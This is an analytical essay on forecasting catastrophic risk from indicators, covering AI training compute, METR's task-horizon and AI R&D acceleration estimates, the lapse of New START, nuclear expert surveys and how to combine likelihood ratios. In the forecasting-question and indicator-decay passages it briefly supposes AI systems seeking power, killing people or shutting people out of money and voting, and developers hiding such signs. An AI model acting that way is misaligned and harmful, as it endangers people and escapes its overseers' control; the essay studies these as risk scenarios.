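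These figures show roughly how much training developers could do in secret. At 40% utilisation, Colossus 2 could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, ten times Grok 4's total, and could reach the threshold in FRI's question in about four months. An outsider can therefore tell that such a run is possible and estimate roughly when runs ten times larger might be. The figures don't show whether anyone has completed such a run, because the owner may use the chips to serve customers or for many smaller experiments.

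A developer's total computing capacity may be a better indicator than its largest single training run, because the total covers initial training, reinforcement learning, experiments and model use, however the developer divides its chips among them. It still doesn't reflect improvements in algorithms. Compute seems to be the best input that outsiders can observe regularly, especially for forecasts several years ahead, but it is a poor substitute for testing a model that already exists.

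### The length of tasks

The testing group METR has a measure that is closer to the outcome. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert takes on tasks at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR uses more than 100 software tasks and times skilled people on most of them. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the agent's success rate.

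In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 196.5 days over the whole record and about every 131 days since 2023. The more recent doubling time is about 4.3 months, compared with 5.2 months for training compute, so on this measure too, capability has lately grown faster than the main input. But METR's earlier set of tasks had given 165 days for the period since 2023, so some of the apparent speed depends on the choice of tasks.

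GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, the task length at which it was expected to succeed half the time. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could do any job for a day, because the tasks are mostly in software, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times used to measure task length are also closer to those of a new contractor than of someone who knows the project. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole.

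METR's time-horizon test also has a limit on how high it can measure, while training compute does not. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the test had too few hard tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure. A forecasting question about time horizons in 2028 could therefore be impossible to resolve when the answer would matter most, because no one has a long enough test.

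### Is AI speeding up AI research?

If AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, progress could be faster than past compute growth would suggest. The pace of research is therefore a more direct sign of when transformative AI will arrive than the size of any training run, but it is also much harder for outsiders to see.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside attempt to measure such acceleration. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

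METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Its main public evidence is that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9.

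When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but had little confidence in the figure.

Faster programming does not necessarily mean faster research. A reader of Thomas Kwa's post on Anthropic's productivity wrote that AI lets their team test more product ideas but has not raised the share that turn out to be good. If programming takes half of a researcher's time and the other half cannot go any faster, even instant programming would only double her output. METR's estimate avoids part of this problem because it starts from how fast the models are improving rather than how much code people write. But METR then has to separate the effect of AI from the effects of more chips,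 more staff and new ideas, and it was least sure about this step.

The public also cannot check the most important part of the case, because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it did this because rivals could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where they depended on the missing evidence.

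Evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen is hard to weigh. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that the full case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. He may be right, since METR had seen the full evidence when it settled on a factor of two. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. For outsiders, METR's conclusion deserves real weight as a well-informed opinion, but less than data that other researchers could reanalyse.

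A forecaster's response to the assessment should also depend on what she expected. Mowshowitz says he made only minor updates because he already expected a large speed-up, and he notes that six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times. By his account, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so the same result should have led Greenblatt to update much more. Cotra, who now works at METR, read the assessment as a sign that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold its safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration".

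AI research can speed up while the risk of catastrophe remains low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Such a threshold is useful only if models cross it before they become dangerous. A forecaster who learns that models have crossed it must still estimate how often such a crossing would lead to disaster, and she cannot get that estimate from compute or the pace of research.

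## What does the status of nuclear arms control tell a forecaster about nuclear risk?

Training compute grows continuously, and outsiders have to estimate it. A treaty's legal status is easier to observe, and it can change on a single day known years in advance. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, was such a treaty.

New START allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on long-range missiles and bombers, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. Each country could make up to 18 on-site inspections a year. They also exchanged data on their forces twice a year and notified each other when they moved or converted weapons. Inspections mattered because satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has but not how many warheads each missile carries.

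The limits covered only part of each arsenal. Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022) cites an estimate that the United States had 5,428 nuclear weapons in February 2022, of which 1,744 were deployed. The deployed total was above 1,550 but did not break the treaty's limit, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead and excluded short-range weapons, such as the roughly 100 American bombs in Europe. A forecasting question about "deployed warheads" therefore has to specify whose counting rules apply.

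### After the treaty ended

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep observing the main limits for a time. The United States declined, saying it wanted a better agreement that included China, as the Russian newspaper Kommersant recounted in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Neither country is now legally bound to stay below the limits, and neither can inspect the other's forces. Outsiders can still estimate the size of both arsenals, but they cannot confirm that they remain within the old limits.

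Talks on a replacement had not begun by December. DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026) reports that the Kremlin's spokesman wanted an early start because such negotiations take a long time. On 19 November, the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

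Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes a possible change in China's position. China has traditionally refused to negotiate until the United States and Russia make deep cuts to their arsenals, but Xi Jinping's statement before the meeting did not repeat that condition. The article also reports that American and Chinese officials have met quietly this year to discuss US allegations that China has resumed nuclear testing.

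China's arsenal, which New START never covered, is growing quickly. By most public estimates it had about 600 warheads in early 2025, while the United States and Russia each had more than 5,000, including retired ones. Wider diplomacy has not gone well either. In May 2026, the conference that reviews the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, ended in deadlock over Iran. Goodman (2026) notes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that each of the previous two conferences had also failed over a single regional issue.

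### How a lapse could raise the risk

Suppose a country has 100 missiles that each carry one warhead but have room for three. While inspections continue, its rival can check that the country has deployed about 100 warheads. Once inspections stop, a cautious planner has to allow for 300 and may ask for more weapons in response. Planners in the first country then make the same kind of assumption about that build-up. Each side can end up with a larger arsenal even if neither wanted one.

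The end of the legal limits also lets this happen faster. Both countries can add warheads to their existing missiles long before they can build new missiles or submarines. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial from an advocacy group, asks the five recognised nuclear powers to promise not to do this.

It helps to split the risk into two parts:

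P(catastrophe) = P(nuclear war) × P(catastrophe | nuclear war)

More warheads would probably make a nuclear war deadlier. Their effect on the likelihood of war is disputed. Mistrust and hurried planning could make war more likely, but some strategists think a larger arsenal makes it less likely by deterring an attack.

Inspections under New START stopped long before the treaty expired in February 2026. The United States and Russia paused them in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. The data exchanges stopped too after Russia suspended its participation in 2023, though Russia said it would keep to the limits. A forecaster who raised her estimate in 2026 because inspectors could no longer visit was therefore responding to a change that was almost six years old. The treaty's expiry ended the legal commitment to the limits, and any effect of that on the number of warheads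 will take time to appear.

### Or does the lapse only reveal a risk?

Treaties also lapse because relations are already bad. If that is the only reason a treaty lapsed, the lapse is evidence of danger but doesn't add to it. A forecaster should then raise her estimate without expecting a new treaty to bring it back down.

Recent history partly supports this reading, since in two cases a dispute came before the talks stopped. The United States broke off its strategic stability talks with Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. China discussed nuclear arms control with the United States in November 2023 but then declined to continue, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan.

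The end of New START may have less to do with hostility between Washington and Moscow than with China's growing arsenal, which makes a limit on only two countries less attractive to the United States. Russia offered to keep to the limits, although without inspections the offer was easy to make and compliance was hard to check. The United States refused at least partly because it wanted to include China, and nine months later the three countries' presidents were making joint declarations. China's growing arsenal is still a reason for concern, but not a new one for a forecaster who had been following it.

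The Shenzhen declaration is weak evidence for similar reasons. In it, the three presidents repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The five recognised nuclear powers had endorsed the same words in January 2022, the month before Russia invaded Ukraine. Governments seem to endorse this statement whether or not relations are about to collapse, so its likelihood ratio must be close to 1.

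### A scheduled event carries little news

Whichever reading is right, the size of the update depends on how far a forecaster expected the lapse. The law of total probability can be rearranged to show this:

P(U|c) − P(U) = P(not c) × [P(U|c) − P(U|not c)]

The left-hand side is how far her forecast moves if c happens. It equals the gap between her two possible forecasts, multiplied by the probability she had given to c not happening.

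Take a forecaster who puts the risk of a nuclear catastrophe at 5% just before the treaty ends. She gives a lapse a 95% chance and would go down to 3% if the two countries somehow renewed the limits. Her forecast after a lapse has to be

(5% − 0.05 × 3%) / 0.95 = 5.1%

She estimates that the risk is about two-thirds higher without the treaty, yet its end raises her forecast by only a tenth of a percentage point. If she had kept the same 2.1-point gap between the two risks but put the chance of a lapse at 50%, her forecast would have risen to about 6.1%.

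| | Lapse expected | Lapse uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a lapse | 95% | 50% |
| Forecast beforehand | 5% | 5% |
| Forecast after a lapse | 5.1% | 6.1% |
| Forecast after a renewal | 3% | 3.9% |
| Likelihood ratio of a lapse | 1.02 | 1.22 |
| Percentage of maximum VOI | 0.13% | 0.59% |

The first forecaster's 5% already includes most of her worry about losing the treaty. If she had thought a lapse only 50% likely a few years earlier, with the same views about what it would mean, her forecast then would have been about 4.1%. It would have risen to 5% as renewal became less likely, leaving very little to add when the treaty lapsed.

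The lapse of New START was easy to foresee. The treaty allowed only one extension, of up to five years, and the two presidents used it in 2021. A replacement treaty would have needed negotiations that never started and the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate. Someone who first heard about the expiry in February 2026 could reasonably have changed her forecast more than others did, but only because she lacked information they already had.

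In late 2025, forecasters could have asked a less certain and more useful question: whether both governments would publicly promise to keep to the limits after the treaty ended. Russia had already made its offer, so a yes was a real possibility, and the American refusal was more informative than the treaty's expiry. Both questions concern the status of arms control, but a forecaster who watched only the treaty's legal force would have asked about its expiry, which was already nearly certain.

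### What nuclear experts said in 2024

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of expert opinion on these risks, run by FRI and the Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce nuclear risk. The researchers first interviewed 14 people with long experience of nuclear policy to find out what would change their minds, then surveyed 110 experts and 41 superforecasters. The ultimate question was whether nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045.

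The median estimate was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. The middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 1% to 18.5%. Few participants came from Eastern Europe or East Asia, so the survey is weak evidence of how Russian or Chinese specialists see the risk.

In the first survey, in spring 2024, experts estimated how likely various events were by 2030 and how each would change their forecasts. At the median, they gave a 5% chance to fighting between Russia and the United States that killed more than 500 people, and would triple their forecasts if it happened. They gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan a 25% chance and would multiply their forecasts by 2.3 if it happened. Summits between rival leaders, or an American promise never to use nuclear weapons first, would not change the median forecast.

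The two medians for Taiwan imply that about 58% of the total risk lies in futures where China invades by 2030 (0.25 × 2.3 = 0.575). But the typical expert gave only a 10% to 15% chance that, if a catastrophe happened, its main cause would be a conflict between China and the United States. An invasion could make a war elsewhere more likely, and medians from different questions need not be consistent. Still, the mismatch is large enough to suggest that some experts overestimated how much an invasion should raise their forecasts.

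The second survey, that summer, covered policies. Participants had to count only what a policy would cause and ignore what its adoption would reveal about the world. The table shows how much the median participant expected each policy to cut the risk, relative to her own forecast, and how likely she thought governments were to adopt it. The last two rows come from small groups of experts, 25 for the New START successor and 10 for the dialogue with China.

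| Policy | Cut in risk: experts | Cut in risk: superforecasters | Chance of adoption: experts | Chance of adoption: superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A secure crisis network linking leaders of all nuclear states | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Reviews by all nuclear states of how they could launch by mistake | 20% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| Shared assessment of AI in nuclear command, with a pause on high-risk uses | 20% | 7% | 20% | 9% |
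| Ratification of the nuclear test ban by all nuclear states | 10% | 5% | 6.5% | 5% |
| An end to the US president's sole authority to launch | 10% | 3% | 10% | 4% |
| A treaty to stop making material for nuclear weapons | 9% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| All six policies above | 50% | 42% | – | – |
| A successor to New START | 20% | – | 20% | – |
| Regular high-level nuclear dialogue between China and the US | 25% | – | 45% | – |

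The 25 experts thought a successor to New START would cut the risk about as much as the reviews of accidental launch, and they ranked it slightly higher among the policies they wanted. They had chosen to answer questions on Russia and NATO, so they may have cared more than other experts about a treaty with Russia. Williams and colleagues warn against comparing policies across such small groups. They also say their list of policies leaned towards restraint and left out most proposals to strengthen nuclear forces, though some experts think those proposals would lower the risk.

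Both of the larger groups rated the crisis network above every treaty. Supporters mostly argued that leaders who can talk quickly are less likely to misunderstand each other, and many cited the Cuban missile crisis. Sceptics answered that some governments already ignore their hotlines. If the supporters are right, a forecaster who watches only treaties may miss changes in communication that matter more.

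### The other nuclear forecasts

In the XPT, the median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100, and the median nuclear expert gave 8%. Their estimates for extinction differed by a much larger ratio. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the two groups disagreed more about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, than about the chance of war. Warhead limits are relevant to that dispute because the amount of smoke depends partly on how many weapons explode.

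The tournament's superforecasters expected more warheads and more nuclear-armed countries than the experts did, yet they thought nuclear weapons were less likely to be used. This is weak evidence against treating a build-up as a strong sign of coming war, because only four nuclear experts answered the question about use, and their median for 2030 was 4.5%, compared with 4% for the superforecasters.

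The XPT and the 2024 survey also show how unstable these forecasts are. In 2022, the median superforecaster gave a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, which is roughly 1.4% by 2045 if the annual risk is constant. Two years later, a different and smaller group of superforecasters gave a 1% chance that they would kill 10 million people by 2045. The second event is far less severe, so its probability should have been higher. Perhaps the first group was reacting to the recent invasion of Ukraine. Choosing a different group or year changes the starting forecast far more than the expected end of a treaty should.

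In March 2022, Metaculus asked 13 of its best forecasters about nuclear escalation that year. Their median probability of a full-scale exchange between the United States and Russia, with each launching at least 100 warheads, was 0.35%. They thought the most likely route was an accident or a false alarm. They started from a rate of 4% a year, based on two serious false alarms in the previous 50 years, so 0.35% implies that at most about one such incident in eleven would end in full-scale war.

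The risk of false alarms is a reason to be cautious about using treaty status as an indicator. New START did not stop radar or computers from failing, and a separate 1988 agreement on announcing missile launches did not expire with it. The lapse would raise the danger from false alarms mainly if it made officers and leaders more likely to believe one. Of the eight questions that Metaculus asked, seven were about nuclear detonations or a full-scale exchange, one was about whether Russia would move nuclear weapons to Belarus, and none was about arms control.

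### The Doomsday Clock

The best-known public indicator of nuclear danger is the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for global catastrophe. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists created the Clock in 1947, and its Science and Security Board now sets it once a year. On 27 January 2026, the board moved it from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The reasons included expiring nuclear treaties, climate change, AI and disinformation, according to UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026).

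The board behaved like a good forecaster in one respect, because it took New START's expiry into account when it made its decision nine days before the treaty ended. CBS News' *“Doomsday Clock” moves to 85 seconds to midnight* reports that the board's chair, Daniel Holz, drew attention to the coming date.

But the Clock has no resolution rule. The board does not say what probability 85 seconds represents, over what period, or how many deaths would count as midnight. So no future event could show that the setting was wrong, and nobody can calculate how much a four-second move should change a forecast. The board also considers several dangers together, so a forecaster can't tell how much of the move was due to nuclear treaties.

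The Clock can also fail to reflect a short crisis, even a very dangerous one, because a board adjusts it once a year at most. It stayed at seven minutes to midnight throughout the two-week Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, probably the closest the world has come to nuclear war, and the next change, in 1963, moved it back to twelve minutes.

A forecaster could write a resolvable question, such as whether the board will move the Clock closer to midnight in January 2027. The answer would reflect the opinions of a small group, much like the answers to FRI's questions about alignment researchers changing their minds. She would probably learn more from the board's written reasons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) urged the United States and Russia to keep to New START's central limits, exchange data as a sign of good faith and begin negotiations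 at once. She could turn each of these steps into a question with a date and a clear answer.

### Has anyone measured the update on treaty status?

The XPT forecasts, the Metaculus project and the Clock did not measure how much the status of arms control should change a forecast of nuclear risk. The 2024 study came closest. Its first survey asked whether pairs of rivals, including the United States and Russia, would sign an agreement by 2030 limiting the number or location of their nuclear warheads or the missiles and bombers that carry them. Participants forecast the risk of catastrophe with and without such an agreement, and their forecasts could reflect both its effects and what its signing would reveal about the risk. Williams and colleagues put the details in an appendix and focus mostly on wars, detonations and new nuclear powers.

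Even that question does not isolate the effect of New START. Participants in 2024 already knew when the treaty would end, so their forecasts for a world without a new agreement included futures in which New START had lapsed. The question is also broad, so even a minor deal on where to station a few missiles would count as a yes.

The policy survey gives a rough idea of the scale. Take an expert at the median of 5% who thinks a successor to New START is 20% likely and would cut her forecast by 20%, to 4%. If she learns that no successor is coming, her forecast should rise to

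(5% − 0.2 × 4%) / 0.8 = 5.25%

This is probably too small, because the 20% cut leaves out what she would learn from a new treaty about relations between the two countries. If signing one would lower her forecast by 60% once she counted that too, the absence of a treaty would raise it to 5.75%. Even if a treaty would remove the risk completely, its absence could raise her forecast only to 6.25%, because she already thought a treaty unlikely. A signed successor treaty would surprise her, so it could change her forecast much more.

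## How should several indicators be read together?

New START has expired, its inspections stopped years earlier, and talks on a successor have not begun. Bad relations between Washington and Moscow would help explain all three warning signs, so a forecaster who raises her probability of nuclear war separately for each may count the same evidence three times.

Suppose she starts at 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19, and two indicators resolve yes, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. She can multiply by both ratios if the indicators are independent given the outcome, meaning that if she knew whether U would happen, the answer to one would not help her predict the other. Her odds then become 9 to 19, and her forecast rises to 32%. If the second indicator only repeats the first, as when two newspapers report the same leaked document, she should multiply only once, which gives 14%.

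Most pairs of indicators overlap partly, and the general rule covers them too:

odds after both = odds before × ratio for the first × ratio for the second, given the first

For the last term, she considers only futures in which the first indicator has resolved yes, and estimates how many times as probable the second is if U will happen than if it won't. If that ratio is 1.5, she ends up at 19%.

Opinions can overlap in the same way. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock imagines a president whose advisers all give a 70% chance that Osama bin Laden is in a certain compound. If they have all read the same file, the president should stay near 70%. If one relies on satellite images, another on informants and another on code-breaking, the president should go higher. Starting from even odds, if each of three independent sources would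 justify 70% on its own, together they justify about 93%.

Tetlock's team used this idea in the IARPA tournament, pushing the crowd's average forecast closer to 0 or 100%. *Edge Master Class 2015* (Tetlock, 2015) reports that the adjustment often made ordinary forecasters almost as accurate as superforecasters. It did little for the superforecasters, probably because they had already shared what they knew.

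### Question clusters

Tetlock combines indicators in a question cluster, a set of small, resolvable questions that each give some evidence about a big one. To judge whether China is becoming more aggressive, for example, he would ask about clashes with Japan around disputed islands, fishing rights in the South China Sea, drone sales and defence spending, because any single answer would settle very little.

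Karger and colleagues add that the questions chosen should each correlate strongly with the long-run outcome and weakly with one another. Their example is a future in which AI displaces many white-collar workers by about 2040, for which experts had nominated three early-warning signs in 2015. Open Philanthropy's (2016) notes from a conversation with Tetlock include examples of such signs. Feats like AlphaGo's then-recent victory at Go, or driverless Ubers by the end of 2017, would be evidence that AI was advancing fast enough to disrupt labour markets.

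Nobody can follow Karger and colleagues' rule exactly, because two indicators that both track the outcome U closely will also track each other. If each has a correlation of 0.8 with U, and they are independent given U, their correlation with each other is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. A better test is whether anything other than U could produce both answers.

*Labor Automation Tournament* describes a present-day cluster of 93 questions on employment in particular occupations, wages, AI adoption, workforce education and the wider labour market. A recession could lower employment and wages in dozens of occupations at once, even if AI had no effect. A forecaster who counted each fall as a separate sign of automation would become far too confident. She would learn more from a fall in employment combined with a rise in AI use in the same occupation, because a recession less easily explains the rise in AI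 use.

*Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* reports that the hub's forecasts mostly agree with published rankings of how exposed each job is to AI, with exceptions such as teachers and warehouse workers. This agreement is reassuring only to the extent that forecasters did not base their forecasts on the rankings.

When Tetlock presented question clusters, the political scientist Margaret Levi objected that China might take each step for its own local reason, and that the steps might not add up to a more aggressive country. Tetlock agreed, but replied that the answers only shift the probabilities. He proposed asking people with rival views how likely each event would be if their own view were correct, and how likely if the other side's were. This addresses Levi's objection only if someone also asks how likely each event would be under the local explanations. A fishing dispute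 that would probably have happened whether or not China was becoming more aggressive has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so even ten such disputes may provide very little evidence.

### Sixteen combined scenarios

FRI has tried asking forecasters about combinations directly. In early 2024, McCaslin and colleagues went back to the superforecasters from their conditional trees study with four of the questions that group had found most informative:

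- AI shuts many people out of money, voting or movement by 2030
- experts judge by 2030 that extinction-level pathogens are feasible and cheap
- AI kills more than a million people by 2050 and the response is ineffectual
- developers shut down an AI that seeks power by 2050

Four yes-or-no questions have sixteen possible combinations of answers. Seven superforecasters estimated how likely each combination was, and how likely extinction from AI would be if that combination occurred. Each forecaster's probabilities for the sixteen combinations had to add up to 100%, and the form showed them the overall forecast their answers implied.

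On average, those answers implied a 0.94% chance of extinction. If all four signs appeared, including AI killing a million people and the world failing to respond, the figure would be 10.7 times as high, or about 10%. If none appeared, it would be 0.3 times as high, or just under 0.3%.

The survey also gives a rough idea of how much the signs overlap. If the pathogen and million-deaths questions both resolved yes, with the other two left open, the forecast would rise to 6.21%, or 6.6 times its starting value. If the other two then resolved yes as well, the forecast would be multiplied by only another 1.6.

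The 10.7 can't fairly be compared with the product of the relative risks that the same people gave for each question separately, which is more than 1,400. The 10.7 is a ratio between two group averages, whereas the separate figures average each person's own multiplier, so one person's hundredfold increase dominates them. Relative risks also don't multiply exactly, because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

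The averages in the scenario survey also include an outlier. Between the main survey in July 2023 and this one, one superforecaster raised their forecast from 1% to 4.2% and another from 0.1% to 0.4%, while the other five did not change theirs. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that recent events or the exercise itself may have caused the changes. A forecast of 4.2% adds 0.6 percentage points to an average of seven people, so the group's multipliers may largely reflect that one person's answers.

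The method also quickly becomes impractical as questions are added. Ten questions would have 1,024 combinations, and Metaculus's 93 would have far too many to handle this way. For a long list, a forecaster could instead group indicators that might share a cause and choose one likelihood ratio for each group.

### When no warning appears

The superforecasters' fall to 0.3 times their starting forecast follows from the same rule as the rise. The likelihood ratio for a sign that fails to appear is

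P(no sign | U) / P(no sign | not U)

If a sign would appear in 60% of futures that lead to U and in 20% of the others, the ratio is 3 when it appears. When it doesn't, the ratio is 40% divided by 80%, or 0.5, and a forecast of 5% falls to 2.6%.

How far the forecast falls when a warning sign doesn't appear depends on how likely the sign was to appear. A rarer sign, with a 6% chance of appearing if catastrophe is coming and a 2% chance if it isn't, would raise the forecast just as much if it appeared, but its absence would lower the forecast only to 4.8%. The concerned experts in the conditional trees study gave a 54% chance that developers would shut down a power-seeking AI by 2050. If no such shutdown happened, their forecasts would fall on average to 0.6 times their starting level, from about 17% to 10%.

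Forecasters can also double-count reassuring evidence. If four signs of the 60%-and-20% kind are independent given the outcome and all fail to appear, the forecast falls from 5% to about 0.3%. If they are four versions of one sign, it should fall only to 2.6%. A forecaster who counts many disasters that have not happened can become complacent this way, especially when most of them lie on the same route to catastrophe.

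Before counting the absence of a warning sign as evidence of safety, a forecaster has to know that someone has looked for it. If nobody has looked for power-seeking behaviour, a lack of reports is almost as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one.

### Joining conditions and setting thresholds

Question-writers often combine several signs into one question. McCaslin and colleagues found that experts did this more than forecasting sites do. Of the 25 alignment questions from the interviews, ten joined conditions on different subjects, eight with AND and two with OR. Joining conditions affects both false alarms, where the question resolves yes but U is not going to happen, and misses, where it resolves no but U is going to happen.

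The table uses invented figures and a starting forecast of 5%. The AND and OR questions each combine two signs of the 60%-and-20% kind, which are independent given the outcome. The last column shows VOI as a percentage of its maximum.

| Question | Yes if U will happen | Yes if it won't (false alarm) | Forecast after yes | Forecast after no | POM VOI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One sign | 60% | 20% | 13.6% | 2.6% | 9.0% |
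| Both signs (AND) | 36% | 4% | 32.1% | 3.4% | 11.9% |
| Either sign (OR) | 84% | 36% | 10.9% | 1.3% | 11.7% |
| One sign, threshold too low | 99% | 95% | 5.2% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| One sign, threshold too high | 3% | 0.1% | 61.2% | 4.9% | 1.5% |

Requiring both indicators before raising an alarm (AND) cuts false alarms from 20% to 4% but raises misses from 40% to 64%. Requiring either one (OR) cuts misses to 16% but raises false alarms to 36%. An AND rule can miss most of the risk. The superforecasters gave only a 2.82% chance that both the pathogen and the million-deaths questions would resolve yes. Although their extinction forecast was 6.21% in those futures, those futures contain less than a fifth of the total extinction risk, so an alarm that needed both signs would miss the rest.

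Two of FRI's questions illustrate the contrast, though they cover different subjects. The first would resolve yes only if spending on AI computation was heavy, experts agreed that alignment is very hard, and safety received too little political attention. The concerned experts gave this a 19% chance, and a yes would have multiplied their forecasts by 4.2 on average. The second would resolve yes if charitable giving collapsed in the United States, corruption rose sharply there or in Europe, or autocracy spread around the world. The same experts gave this a 43% chance but would hardly have changed their forecasts after a yes, which makes sense because so many unrelated events could produce one.

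McCaslin and colleagues suspect that most of the best questions are compound, because adding independent information usually makes a good question a little better. The table is consistent with this, but asking about the two signs separately would be worth 17.5% of the maximum, more than either combination, because a single yes or no loses the information about which sign appeared. Compound questions make more sense when forecasters have little time, or when one condition changes the meaning of another, as when an ineffectual response changes what a million deaths would mean.

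The last two rows of the table show two mistakes in placing a threshold. The first is to set it so low that it will be crossed almost regardless of the risk, and the second is to set it so high that crossing it would be alarming but almost certainly won't happen. FRI's interviewers later wondered whether their 10% floor was too low to prevent the second mistake, because experts sometimes think dangerous events in their own field are more likely than superforecasters do. A forecaster could put the chance of an event at 1% when an expert puts it at 10%. For a quantity such as training compute or deaths, organisers can ask forecasters for the number itself and let each reader choose a threshold.

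### How indicators decay

An indicator can keep its name but lose its value, for example when people change what they mean by a word. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* puts the share of workers who used AI daily in May 2026 at only 15%, but its forecasters point out that some people think of AI only as chatbots and overlook the AI in their other tools. If workers start to count those tools, the figure will rise even if nobody works differently.

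FRI's question-writers tried to guard against this. One question asks whether leading systems learned through what experts "in 2022 would" have considered long-horizon reinforcement learning, and others state sums of money in 2023 dollars. The dollar figures should hold up well, but the reinforcement learning question relies on a panel in 2030 remembering how people used that term eight years earlier.

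Sources of data can also disappear. Another FRI question depends on a survey of the leaders of six alignment organisations, including the Future of Humanity Institute, which Oxford University closed in April 2024, four months before FRI published the question. A question that relies on the judgement of one named researcher, Joe Carlsmith, is better protected, because a panel would replace him if he were unavailable. AI developers can stop disclosing training compute, and governments can stop exchanging data on their weapons, so forecasters should decide in advance how to treat a missing figure. If an organisation is more likely to withhold bad news than good, its silence is weak evidence of danger.

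Indicators decay most harmfully when the people they are meant to monitor can control the answer. One popular question is whether OpenAI will announce that it has solved the alignment of superintelligent AI, and OpenAI would have commercial reasons to announce this early. FRI's power-seeking question has the opposite problem, because a developer embarrassed by a system's behaviour could retire the system quietly and call the decision routine. Both are examples of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people have a reason to influence it.

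If developers might hide a warning sign in futures that lead to disaster, both seeing it and not seeing it should change the forecast less. Without concealment, the sign discussed earlier has a 60% chance of being seen in those futures and a 20% chance in others. If developers would hide it half the time in the disaster futures, the 60% falls to 30%. Seeing the sign then raises the forecast from 5% to 7.3% instead of 13.6%, and not seeing it lowers the forecast to 4.4% instead of 2.6%.

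### Monitors in use

In October 2024, Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong reputation in short-run competitions, published one of the broadest lists of possible precursors to existential catastrophe. Seven members estimated the chance that each kind of disaster would directly kill more than a million people in a single year within the next decade. They gave 23% to war, 22% to a natural pandemic, 10% to AI and 2.2% to biological weapons.

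Adding these figures together can count the same disaster more than once. An AI-designed biological weapon used in a third world war would count under AI, biological weapons, war and world war, which has its own row at 12%. The whole list adds up to 98%, which would make a disaster on this scale almost certain. Leaving out the world war row and treating the rest as independent gives about 61%, and the overlaps should make the true figure lower still.

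The forecasters' evidence overlaps too. In their comments on war, AI and biological weapons, some of them start from Metaculus forecasts, so any agreement between them partly reflects that shared source. Even so, their estimates for AI range from 1% to 40%.

The million-death threshold is also high for an early-warning system. One member notes that the Rwandan genocide killed about 800,000 people in 100 days, which would fall short of it. The group also gave 21% to "the unexpected", meaning disasters that are not on the list, and no set of indicators can cover those well.

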